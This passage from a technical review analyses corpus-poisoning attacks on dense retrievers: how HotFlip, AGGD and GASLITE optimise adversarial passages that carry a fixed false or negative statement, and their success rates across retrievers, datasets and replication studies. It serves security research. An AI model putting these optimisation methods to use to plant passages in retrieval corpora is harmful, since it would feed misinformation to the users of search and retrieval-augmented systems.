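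The tiers address a different problem, that a useful replacement may rank too low for the first tier, but they do not solve it completely either. With five candidates per position and a vocabulary of 32,500, AGGD would need 6,500 failed steps in a row to test every replacement. Su and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps in total, so a stalled search may be at a local optimum or may not yet have tested a replacement that would help.

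### How GASLITE works

GASLITE stands for "Gradient-based Approximated Search for maLIcious Text Embeddings". Ben-Tov and Sharif use it to optimise a "trigger" of 100 tokens that follows the attacker's fixed statement. Their standard settings give the following procedure:

1. Calculate the query centroid.
2. Start with a trigger of ordinary text, which the language model GPT-2 generates as a continuation of the fixed statement.
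3. Create 50 variants of the trigger, each with one randomly chosen token replaced at random. Calculate the gradient for each variant and average the 50 gradients at each position.
4. Choose 20 positions at random.
5. At the first of these positions, use the averaged gradient to select 128 candidate tokens, and add the current token as a further option.
6. Discard any candidate whose tokens would change when someone converts them to text and back.
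7. Score the remaining candidates exactly and adopt the best.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 at the next chosen position, starting from the trigger as it now stands, until all 20 are done.
9. Return to step 3, for a total of 100 iterations.

The first change from HotFlip is the averaging in step 3. For the variants $\tilde t^{(1)},\dots,\tilde t^{(50)}$, the gradient at position $i$ becomes

$$g_i=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\nabla_{e_i^{(j)}}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\bar q,\tilde t^{(j)}\big)$$

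where $\bar q$ is the query centroid and $e_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ in variant $j$. The average takes in the slope at nearby passages, and so reflects more of the area into which a replacement may move the trigger.

The example from the previous section shows the effect. The passage "drum moss" has six one-token variants, counting every replacement at both positions. Averaging the gradients over all six gives these estimates for replacing "drum" under cosine similarity:

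| Replacement | Gain estimated from one gradient | Gain estimated from the average | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| tide | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| moss | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| lamp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The averaged gradient correctly moves "lamp" from first place to last, and its estimates are much closer to the actual gains, but it still ranks "tide" above "moss". The example makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the six variants include the passages whose scores the gradient is used to predict. A real trigger has about three million one-token variants, and GASLITE samples 50 of them.

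Ben-Tov and Sharif took averaging from an earlier method, ARCA, which averages over replacements at one fixed position, but they vary tokens at many positions. This suits GASLITE's second change, reusing the same gradient for 20 positions. By the time the search reaches the twentieth position, it may already have replaced 19 other tokens, so a gradient accurate only for the original trigger would be out of date.

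GASLITE changes several tokens per iteration, but it chooses them one at a time and never accepts a lower score. Starting from "fern fern" in the earlier example, it would get stuck just as AGGD does.

The third change is the check in step 6. During the search, GASLITE rejects token combinations that would change when the retriever tokenises the text again. For example, if the search places the fragments "foot" and "ball" next to each other, they form "football", which a BERT tokeniser encodes as a single token. The changed passage may score lower.

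### What each change contributes

To measure the value of each change, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed them one at a time. They attacked the retriever E5 with one passage aimed at queries about Harry Potter, and ran each version five times:

| Version | Average cosine similarity | ASR@10 | Relative loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% | |
| One position per iteration | 0.973 | 80.7% | 5% |
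| No check on decoding | 0.971 | 74.4% | 12% |
| No gradient averaging | 0.966 | 71.2% | 16% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise these losses as 5–16% of the full version's success rate. In percentage points, the losses are 3.9, 10.2 and 13.4. The evidence is weakest for changing several positions, because 3.9 points is not much more than the standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs of the one-position version.

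Very small differences in similarity correspond to large differences in attack success. Without gradient averaging, the similarity falls by less than 0.01, yet the passage drops out of the top ten for one query in seven. E5's scores occupy a narrow range, and even random queries and unrelated toxic statements have an average similarity of 0.69. Many genuine passages therefore score almost the same, so a slightly better search can move the adversarial passage above a lot of them.

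A fourth version, also without gradient averaging, calculated the similarity to each query separately instead of using the centroid. Its success rate was only 7.2%. The two calculations are equivalent, so the only advantage of using the centroid is speed. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the poor result to the slower calculation, and note that they had optimised their code for the centroid, which may exaggerate the difference.

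This suggests that the versions ran for the same length of time rather than the same number of iterations. If so, the one-position version completed many more than 100 iterations, which would help explain its small loss. In 100 iterations, it could have made at most 100 replacements, compared with 2,000 for the full version.

The experiment covers one topic and one retriever, and it measures success on the queries used for the optimisation. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose this setting to compare the versions as optimisers, separately from how well the passages work on new queries. The results give good reason to think that averaging and the decoding check help, but the sizes of the losses could be quite different for another model, especially one with a wider range of scores.

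They also varied the settings:

- Averaging over only a few variants already gave most of the benefit.
- Changing more positions per iteration helped, but took longer because the search has to handle the positions one after another.
- Between 100 and 200 candidates per position worked best.
- Longer triggers gave higher similarity up to about 200 tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif settled on 100 to keep the whole passage within the normal length for MS MARCO.

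The third result, that larger candidate sets do worse, is puzzling because the search scores every candidate exactly and adopts the best, so adding poor candidates cannot make a step worse. Ben-Tov and Sharif's suggestion that the extra candidates are of lower quality therefore does not explain it. If the runs had a time limit, a more likely explanation is that larger sets take longer to search. A better choice at one step could also lead a greedy search to a worse passage in the end.

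The initial text mattered little. In a test with three topics and three random runs per topic, five kinds of starting text gave average success rates between 54% and 58%. A trigger that began as repeated exclamation marks did best, but the standard deviations were 16 to 19 percentage points, so the results don't show that any starting text is better than another. Leaving out the fixed statement, so that the search could optimise the entire passage, raised the average from 53% to 59%, again with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Including a readable message thus seems to lower the attack's success rate only slightly.

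### Comparing the work

The simplest measure of cost is the number of candidate passages that the encoder has to process. For one adversarial passage, the published settings give these totals:

| | HotFlip (Zhong and colleagues) | AGGD | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or iterations | 5,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Gradient calculations | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Rounds of exact scoring | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
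| Candidates per round | 100 | 150 | 128 |
| Candidates scored in total | 500,000 | 300,000 | 256,000 |
| Maximum number of replacements | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

GASLITE runs 100 iterations with 20 rounds of scoring in each, so it goes through 2,000 rounds, as AGGD does in its 2,000 steps. The total numbers of candidates are also similar. GASLITE's total is approximate, because the decoding check removes some candidates before scoring and the current token adds one to each round.

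Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that changing several positions per iteration saves gradient calculations, because all 20 positions use the same gradient. This helps offset the extra calculations needed for averaging. GASLITE makes 50 gradient calculations for 20 possible replacements, or 2.5 per possible replacement, compared with one for AGGD. If GASLITE changed only one position per iteration, it would need 50. Gradients are a small part of the total computation in either method, since both score at least 50 candidates for every gradient calculation.

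These totals count every encoder run equally, but each GASLITE run processes more than three times as much text as a run in the AGGD example. GASLITE's passages contain 100 optimised tokens plus the fixed statement, while the AGGD passage has 30 tokens. In total, GASLITE would process at least 25.6 million tokens and AGGD 9 million.

A comparison with equal running time avoids some of these difficulties. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave GASLITE and three other methods 4,000 seconds each on the same type of graphics card, with five random starts, again using E5 and queries about Harry Potter. The other methods were Zhong and colleagues' version of HotFlip, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and ARCA. Researchers developed GCG and ARCA to find inputs that make language models produce particular outputs, and Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted them to maximise similarity to the query centroid. GASLITE reached the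 highest similarity and success rate, and its results varied least between runs, even though it chooses its variants and positions at random.

The comparison probably favours GASLITE somewhat, because Ben-Tov and Sharif examined its settings on E5 and the same topic, while the other methods' settings followed those that GCG's developers had chosen for language models. They did not include AGGD, so there is no direct evidence on whether it searches better than GASLITE. The two methods' published success rates are not directly comparable, because the experiments differ in passage length, target queries and whether the passage carries a message.

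Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, provide broader evidence that HotFlip is a weak optimiser. They compared 14 search methods on four language models, giving each the same computing budget, and HotFlip came last by a statistically significant margin. When they repeated the comparison for corpus poisoning on four embedding models, the order of the methods was largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. They also observe that research on corpus poisoning has mostly kept to older methods like HotFlip. A low success rate with HotFlip is therefore poor evidence that a retriever is safe, because a better method might find a passage that HotFlip missed.

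## Controlled tests with full access to the retriever

Zhong and colleagues tested HotFlip on five retrievers, and later papers generally use their attack as the baseline. They optimised 50-token passages for 5,000 steps each on the training queries of Natural Questions or MS MARCO. They then added the passages to the same dataset's corpus and ran the held-out test queries. The table gives the ASR@20 in percent for 1, 10 and 50 added passages:

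| Retriever | Dataset | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| | MS MARCO | 75.2 | 92.2 | 98.6 |
| Contriever-MS | Natural Questions | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| | MS MARCO | 2.4 | 20.9 | 34.9 |
| ANCE | Natural Questions | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| | MS MARCO | 0.0 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| DPR-mul (several training sets) | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
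| | MS MARCO | 0.0 | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| DPR-nq (Natural Questions only) | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| | MS MARCO | 0.1 | 2.6 | 13.9 |

Contriever retrieved a single adversarial passage for 84.2% of the Natural Questions test queries, while DPR-nq retrieved one for none of them. For the other retrievers trained on labelled pairs, the rate was 2.4% or less. The Contriever result is therefore a poor guide to dense retrievers in general. The figures for Contriever-MS are the least settled, because other studies report very different rates.

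Adding passages made the attack more successful against every retriever, but with diminishing returns. Against DPR-nq, 50 passages succeeded on 18.8% of the 3,452 test queries in Natural Questions, or about 13 queries per passage. Zhong and colleagues also tried 500 passages on this dataset, and at least half of the test queries then retrieved one of them with every retriever. A success rate of exactly 50% would be about 3.5 queries per passage. The poisoning rate is still below 0.02%, but each passage needs its own search, so producing 500 requires scoring 250 million candidate passages. Zhong and colleagues say they used 50 passages in most of their experiments because their computing power was limited.

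### Length, message and type of retriever

Lengthening the passages beyond 20 tokens did not raise the success rate. With 50 passages against Contriever-MS on Natural Questions, the rate was 63.5% at 10 tokens, 81.6% at 20, 80.9% at 50 and 79.2% at 100. The search may partly explain the plateau. If the number of steps stayed at 5,000, HotFlip visited each position about 50 times in a 100-token passage, compared with 500 times in a 10-token one.

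A fixed message made a much larger difference. Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a false statement about the government and optimised only the tokens after it. This lowered the success rate against Contriever on Natural Questions from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. With a fixed statement, GASLITE lost only about six points in the test on E5. The two results do not conflict, because GASLITE had 100 free tokens after the statement and a better search.

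ColBERT was harder to attack than most of the single-vector models. It scores texts token by token, so changing one token affects only part of the score. With 50 passages of 50 tokens, the attack succeeded on 11.5% of the Natural Questions test queries. Lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%, the best result against ColBERT. This is slightly above the 18.8% for DPR-nq, but the ColBERT passages were five times as long.

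The attack failed against BM25. Zhong and colleagues searched for passages with the highest average BM25 score for each group of queries, and found passages that repeated a single word, such as "what". None of the 50 passages reached the top 20 for any test query. A common question word raises the average because many queries contain it, but it adds little to each BM25 score, so genuine passages rank higher by matching the rarer terms. The 50 passages optimised for Contriever also had a 0% success rate against BM25. Maximising average similarity therefore does not work against keyword search, though other methods may, such as filling a page with the terms of one expected query.

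### AGGD, HotFlip and random replacement

Su and colleagues report far higher success rates, but their adversarial passages competed with only 10,000 passages sampled from each corpus. The full Natural Questions corpus is 268 times as large, and the full MS MARCO corpus 884 times. A smaller corpus contains fewer good answers to outrank, so these figures are useful for comparing search methods but not for estimating the risk to a full-sized system.

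All three methods in the comparison used 30-token passages, 2,000 steps and 150 candidates per step. Random replacement ignores the gradient. The table gives the average ASR@20 for one adversarial passage over four runs, with the standard deviation:

| Retriever | Dataset | AGGD | HotFlip | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 91.1 ± 0.9 | 80.2 ± 0.9 |
| | MS MARCO | 85.5 ± 3.8 | 83.7 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 7.2 |
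| Contriever-MS | Natural Questions | 63.5 ± 8.7 | 58.4 ± 4.5 | 32.5 ± 2.6 |
| | MS MARCO | 24.4 ± 17.4 | 22.7 ± 12.0 | 14.0 ± 13.5 |
| ANCE | Natural Questions | 80.9 ± 4.8 | 65.7 ± 2.5 | 31.0 ± 4.3 |
| | MS MARCO | 93.6 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 9.2 | 49.4 ± 11.2 |
| DPR-mul | Natural Questions | 6.9 ± 1.7 | 5.4 ± 0.4 | 3.7 ± 0.9 |
| | MS MARCO | 12.8 ± 3.9 | 9.9 ± 1.9 | 6.4 ± 2.5 |
| DPR-nq | Natural Questions | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
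| | MS MARCO | 5.2 ± 1.0 | 5.8 ± 2.0 | 2.9 ± 1.9 |

On ANCE, AGGD beat HotFlip by 15.24 percentage points on Natural Questions and 17.44 on MS MARCO. Based on the variation between runs, the first gap is roughly five times its standard error and the second more than three times. On the other four retrievers, every difference was less than twice its standard error, and HotFlip did slightly better on DPR-nq with MS MARCO. The paper's introduction gives AGGD's MS MARCO rate on ANCE as 65.68%, but that is HotFlip's rate on Natural Questions.

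The MS MARCO results probably rest on far fewer test queries than the 6,980 that Su and colleagues list. Every rate in their main MS MARCO results equals a whole number divided by 172, which is what four runs of 43 queries each would produce. If so, HotFlip's lead on DPR-nq comes from a single query in one of the four runs.

The gradient adds little on Contriever. Random replacement, which does not use it, still reached 80.2% of the queries in Natural Questions, compared with 91.1% for HotFlip. On ANCE, using the gradient more than doubled the rate, from 31.0% to 65.7%. Much of an attack's success on Contriever may therefore be due to the retriever, so ANCE is the better test of a search method. DPR is less useful for this purpose because every method did badly on it.

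The cut-off k also affects the comparison. Su and colleagues report AGGD's success on Natural Questions for several values of k:

| Retriever | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@20 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 85.1 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| ANCE | 16.4 | 49.6 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 98.2 |

When an adversarial passage reached Contriever's top 20, it was usually the first result, but on ANCE it was first for only about one query in six. AGGD's advantage over HotFlip on ANCE shrinks to 3.3 points at k = 100, because both methods get a passage into the top 100 for nearly every query.

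Su and colleagues repeated the test with ten passages, but the published results look wrong. On ANCE with Natural Questions, AGGD's rate rose only from 80.9% to 82.1%, and HotFlip's fell from 65.7% to 63.5%. In Zhong and colleagues' test, going from one passage to ten raised the rate from 1.0% to 14.7%. Su and colleagues also found large gains from ten passages on other datasets. Their ten-passage figures for Natural Questions and MS MARCO may come from single passages, so they are weak evidence of how much adding passages helps.

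### GASLITE on nine retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif carried out the broadest white-box test, using the full MS MARCO corpus and nine retrievers. Four of the retrievers do not appear earlier in this report. Arctic is a BERT-style model that Snowflake made by training E5 further. GTR-T5 uses the encoder of the language model T5. aMPNet and mMPNet share the pretrained model MPNet, but aMPNet uses cosine similarity and mMPNet uses the dot product.

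Every adversarial passage again opened with a fixed negative statement. The table gives the ASR@10 in percent for queries on one concept and for arbitrary queries. The last column is the estimate for an ideal attack that could place 100 vectors directly in the embedding space:

| Retriever | Similarity | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | Arbitrary, 100 passages | Arbitrary, 100 ideal vectors |
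|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
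| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

#### A known single query

Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to attack 50 queries one at a time, with the attacker knowing the exact query. The adversarial passage was the top result for every query on all nine retrievers. The fixed statement alone never reached the top ten.

Much simpler methods often worked too. Copying the query into the passage after the statement put the passage in the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. HotFlip did so for between 27% and 100%, and it did worse than copying the query on E5, GTR-T5 and Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to HotFlip's passages turning into different tokens when they are converted to text and tokenised again, which GASLITE's decoding check prevents.

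One example shows how far an optimised passage can outscore genuine text. The query asks for the name of the horse ridden by Hopalong Cassidy, a fictional cowboy. Contriever-MS scored the best genuine passage, which contains the answer, at 1.97, the query itself at 2.36 and the adversarial passage at 4.29. A passage can outscore an exact copy of the query under the dot product if its embedding has a large enough norm, but not under cosine similarity. E5, which uses cosine similarity, scored the adversarial passage at 0.976 and the best genuine one at 0.905 for the same query.

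#### Unseen queries on one concept

For the concept attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight nouns that recur in MS MARCO queries, including "Potter", "iPhone", "vaccine" and "mortgage". Each appears in between 116 and 494 queries. The attacker received half of these queries, and the attack was tested on the other half. With ten passages, or about 0.0001% of the corpus, GASLITE reached more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. On all nine, an adversarial passage appeared in the top 100 results for nearly every query.

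Averaged over the retrievers and concepts, GASLITE reached about 60% of the unseen queries, compared with 16% for the HotFlip baseline and 1% for the baseline of passages filled with sample queries. The gap between GASLITE and HotFlip is partly due to converting HotFlip's tokens to text, but GASLITE stayed ahead when Ben-Tov and Sharif submitted those tokens directly.

A baseline tested whether ordinary, relevant text would work as well as GASLITE's optimised text. For each group of sample queries, a language model read the top result for each query and wrote a single summary, which was added after the fixed statement. On E5, ten of these passages reached 18% of the unseen Potter queries and 2% of the mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE, even though the baseline had the advantage of reading the corpus. Relevance to the topic alone evidently doesn't explain the attack's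 success.

A random split of search queries could make the test too easy, because popular questions may appear in both halves in slightly different words. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore repeated the test on the 30% of test queries least similar to any the attacker had seen. The success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries, so near-duplicates account for only a small part of the result. The queries in each set still share a noun, and the attack may succeed less often on queries about the same subject that don't use it.

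The results also vary considerably between concepts. With ten passages, the standard deviation across the eight concepts was 8 to 15 percentage points on every retriever except the two Contriever models. The 38% average on MiniLM therefore combines much higher results on some concepts with much lower results on others.

#### Arbitrary queries

In the hardest setting, the attacker had 25,000 training queries on all subjects, 5% of the MS MARCO training set, and 100 passages were tested on about 7,000 unseen queries. The success rate was 5–20% for four of the nine models, far higher for the two Contriever models, and lower for GTR-T5, MiniLM and aMPNet, although Ben-Tov and Sharif describe it as 5–20% for most models.

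The ANCE results agree fairly well with the earlier work. Zhong and colleagues measured an ASR@20 of 11.6% on MS MARCO using HotFlip with 50 passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif used HotFlip with 100 passages that also carried a message and measured an ASR@10 of 5.1%, compared with 12.9% for GASLITE. Contriever is again an exception. GASLITE reached 93.6% against it, but HotFlip reached only 4.4%, despite its success in the original experiments, where the passages did not have to carry a message.

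GASLITE did better on Natural Questions than on MS MARCO against all four retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested. Its success rate rose from 9.5% to 45.4% on E5, from 12.9% to 41.3% on ANCE, from 53.9% to 73.1% on Contriever-MS and from 0.9% to 3.7% on MiniLM. They suggest that MS MARCO's queries are harder to cover. Natural Questions also has less than a third as many passages, which may contribute to the difference.

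The ideal vectors help to show whether a low success rate is due to the spread of the queries or to a weak search. On MiniLM, even 100 ideal vectors would reach only 1.3% of the queries, so a better search could hardly improve on GASLITE's 0.9%. The queries are too spread out for 100 passages placed at the centres of their groups to reach many of them. On Arctic, ideal vectors would reach 81.1%, compared with GASLITE's 18.6%. A stronger search might therefore reach many more queries, provided that texts with embeddings close to those vectors exist. The same applies to E5, where the figures are 47.1% and 9.5%.

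These estimates are not strict upper limits. K-means may not find the best grouping, and for dot-product models Ben-Tov and Sharif set the length of each ideal vector to the 99th percentile of embedding lengths for genuine passages, which a real attack can exceed.

Attacking a single concept takes modest computing power. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that GASLITE needs about 55 minutes to produce each passage against E5 on an ordinary graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At that rate, ten passages would take around nine hours and 100 passages nearly four days, though an attacker with several cards could divide the work.

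### The same passages on other datasets

An attacker may not know which questions a system's users ask or what its corpus contains. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this matters by taking 50 passages optimised against Contriever on one dataset and adding them to the corpora of others. The retriever stayed the same, so this is cross-corpus generalisation, not transfer between models. The table gives the ASR@20 in percent. For its last column, they took the passages made from Natural Questions but gave each test query only one of them, the passage made for the nearest group of training queries:

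| Target dataset | Passages from Natural Questions | Passages from MS MARCO | Natural Questions, nearest group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 97.9 | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| Quora (similar questions) | 97.2 | 98.3 | 80.2 |
| MS MARCO | 95.3 | – | 76.3 |
| FiQA | 94.1 | 96.8 | 74.0 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical) | 90.0 | 100.0 | 72.0 |
| SCIDOCS | 76.1 | 71.4 | 28.6 |
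| ArguAna | 69.6 | 69.8 | 22.2 |

Passages optimised on general questions about Wikipedia were retrieved for 94.1% of the finance queries in FiQA. The rate was lowest on ArguAna, which has the smallest corpus of the eight datasets, and 100% on HotpotQA, which has more than five million passages. The kind of query evidently mattered more in these tests than corpus size. The TREC-COVID figures are less precise than the others because that dataset has only 50 test queries.

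Zhong and colleagues reasonably conclude from the last column that similar questions across datasets do not fully explain why the attack generalises. If they did, the passage made for the nearest group should do almost as well as all 50 together. It did on HotpotQA, where the questions are also about Wikipedia. On SCIDOCS, however, the rate fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so most of the affected queries retrieved a passage made for another group. Having 50 chances instead of one accounts for part of the drop, but on Natural Questions itself the same restriction lowered the rate only from 99.4% to 94.2%. The experiment was run only on Contriever, so the result may reflect that model's unusual weakness.

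Su and colleagues extended the test to four other retrievers. NFCorpus and SciFact contain medical and scientific documents and have 3,633 and 5,183 of them; for the larger datasets the 10,000-passage samples applied again. The table gives the ASR@20 for one AGGD passage made from MS MARCO queries:

| Target dataset | Contriever | ANCE | Contriever-MS | DPR-mul | DPR-nq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
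| Quora | 86.9 | 91.1 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| FiQA | 86.5 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| NFCorpus | 52.6 | 69.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| SciFact | 29.1 | 30.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| SCIDOCS | 23.2 | 31.9 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

Attacks generalised much less reliably on retrievers other than Contriever. The attack on ANCE, for instance, reached 93.6% of queries on MS MARCO but 18.0% on FiQA. ANCE had the higher rate on four of these five datasets, although Su and colleagues conclude that the Contriever models remain the most vulnerable. The Contriever-MS averages are particularly uncertain, with standard deviations of 16 to 23 points on every dataset except SciFact.

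On DPR-nq, the passage scored 26.0% on Quora and 5.2% on MS MARCO, the dataset it came from. This may be because a passage that ranks below most of MS MARCO's good answers can still rank above the answers available in Quora.

AGGD's advantage over HotFlip also transferred only partly to other datasets. On ANCE, AGGD did better on all five target datasets, whether the passage came from Natural Questions or MS MARCO. On Contriever with passages from Natural Questions, HotFlip had the higher average on four of the five, although most of the gaps were small relative to the variation between runs. With ten passages, HotFlip often overtook AGGD on Contriever-MS and both versions of DPR. On SCIDOCS with Contriever-MS, ten HotFlip passages from MS MARCO reached 68.1% of queries, compared with 41.7% for ten AGGD passages.

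Tests of which source queries work best also gave mixed results. In the single-passage tests by Su and colleagues, passages optimised on MS MARCO queries generally did better than those optimised on Natural Questions queries, perhaps because MS MARCO has more training queries. Zhong and colleagues found that MS MARCO was the better source for FiQA and TREC-COVID, but Natural Questions was better for FEVER and SCIDOCS.

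Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE's passages for arbitrary queries also generalise to other datasets. They made passages from MS MARCO and Natural Questions and tested them on others, including Quora, FiQA and SciFact. The success rate was noticeably higher on FiQA and SciFact, which each cover a single field. They suggest that a varied set of source queries produces passages that suit many narrower sets. This does not fit well with the single-passage results of Su and colleagues, since SciFact was one of their hardest targets. However, GASLITE used 100 passages to cover the source queries, and one of them may lie close to a narrow field that a single passage would miss.

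### Attacks without sample queries

Poisoned passages can generalise across corpora, so an attacker has less need for a system's own queries and can use a public dataset instead. For arbitrary queries on Contriever, passages made from Natural Questions were retrieved for 95.3% of MS MARCO queries, compared with 98.6% for passages made from MS MARCO itself.

An attacker interested in one concept may not find enough suitable queries in a public dataset, but can ask a language model to write some. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 250 queries for each of their eight concepts. They used GASLITE to optimise passages on the generated queries, then tested those passages on the real queries. The results were sometimes comparable to those with real sample queries and sometimes worse, and Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the attack as highly sensitive to the quality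 of the generated set.

The experiment nearly removed the need for sample queries, but the prompt still included three for each concept. The prompt also required the language model to use the concept's name in every query, which suited the test because the researchers had chosen the concepts from nouns in the real queries. A system's users may phrase their questions differently, and an attacker who guessed the phrasing wrongly would probably do worse. Even so, the experiment weakens one possible objection to the concept attack, that it seems to require search logs an outsider could not obtain.

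### Newer retrievers and those built on language models

The retrievers in the experiments described so far have at most about 125 million parameters, while many of the best current embedding models are built on much larger language models. The 2025 conference version of the GASLITE paper includes two of these, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding (built on Qwen3) and the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella (built on Qwen2). Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested GTE-ModernBERT, which uses a modern successor to BERT. All three models use cosine similarity.

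The table gives the share of 50 known queries for which the adversarial passage was the top result, and the ASR@10 for unseen queries on one concept with ten passages. The second figure is the average over the same eight concepts as before, with the standard deviation:

| Retriever | Known query, copied into the passage | Known query, GASLITE | One concept, GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella (1.5 billion) | 38% | 96% | 20.3% ± 9.3 |
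| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion) | 98% | 96% | 43.0% ± 17.0 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 16% | 100% | 53.5% ± 14.3 |

For known queries, the attack succeeded almost as consistently on the two models built on language models as on the older models. On each of the two, GASLITE put its passage in the top ten for all 50 queries and in first place for 48. On Qwen3-Embedding, an attacker who knows the query needs neither gradients nor access to the model's weights, because copying the query after the harmful statement gave the top result for 49 of the 50 queries.

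The concept attack was less successful. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that it reaches the top ten for most queries, but on average it did so only against GTE-ModernBERT. Its success rate against Qwen3-Embedding was 43.0%, well below the 64% average for the nine older retrievers, although they consider the model about as vulnerable as the average older one. The 64% average includes the two Contriever models, against which the attack hardly ever failed. The average for the five older models that use cosine similarity was 52%, so Qwen3-Embedding was somewhat more resistant than a typical model in that group. Stella, at 20.3%, had a lower rate than any of the nine older retrievers.

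Here too, the attack's success rate varied widely by concept. On Qwen3-Embedding, it succeeded on 74.2% of the unseen queries about Potter and 25.8% of those about iPhones. On Stella, the rate ranged from 11.3% for mortgages to 35.5% for Potter.

Stella's low rate could mean that its embeddings are hard to exploit or that GASLITE searches such a model badly. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that the search is the cause and expect better results from settings adapted to larger models, but they did not test this. An estimate with ideal vectors, like the one that exposed the large gap on Arctic, would help decide between the two explanations, but they do not report one for Stella. The tests show that an attacker with full access can target a known query or a narrow topic on small retrievers built on language models. They give no success rate for the broad attack that Zhong and colleagues introduced,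 because Ben-Tov and Sharif did not attack these three retrievers for arbitrary queries.

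## Repeat studies and why reported success rates differ

Published success rates for the same attack on the same retriever can differ widely. For one HotFlip passage against ANCE on Natural Questions, Zhong and colleagues report 1.0%, while two versions of the AGGD paper by Su and colleagues report 26.8% and 65.7%. Most of this difference comes from how the researchers measured success. Some rates differ even when researchers rerun the same code.

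### Repeating the HotFlip experiments

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues ran Zhong and colleagues' code on the same five retrievers and two datasets, with the same passage length, number of steps and number of candidates. They used five random seeds, except in the tests with 50 passages, which they could afford to run only once. They also wrote a faster version of the attack that uses the query centroid, and ran it with five seeds throughout. The table gives the ASR@20 in percent, with the standard deviation between runs where there were several:

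| Retriever | Dataset | 1 passage: published | 1 passage: re-run | 1 passage: centroid version | 50 passages: published | 50 passages: re-run | 50 passages: centroid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 84.2 | 80.1 ± 2.7 | 73.1 ± 19.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |
| | MS MARCO | 75.2 | 62.3 ± 5.0 | 56.3 ± 13.4 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 97.2 ± 2.7 |
| Contriever-MS | Natural Questions | 0.5 | 48.4 ± 1.3 | 44.6 ± 21.2 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 ± 2.4 |
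| | MS MARCO | 2.4 | 9.8 ± 2.7 | 8.8 ± 5.8 | 34.9 | 95.3 | 90.7 ± 2.9 |
| ANCE | Natural Questions | 1.0 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 ± 0.7 |
| | MS MARCO | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 19.5 ± 3.2 |
| DPR-mul | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 ± 0.7 |
| | MS MARCO | 0.0 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 0.5 ± 0.9 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 30.2 ± 3.6 |
| DPR-nq | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 ± 0.4 |
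| | MS MARCO | 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the original findings are largely reproducible, with some minor discrepancies. This fits the results for ANCE and Contriever, but the discrepancy on DPR-nq is large. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 7.0% of queries in the re-run, compared with the published 18.8%. The dataset has 3,452 test queries, so the choice of queries adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty to either figure.

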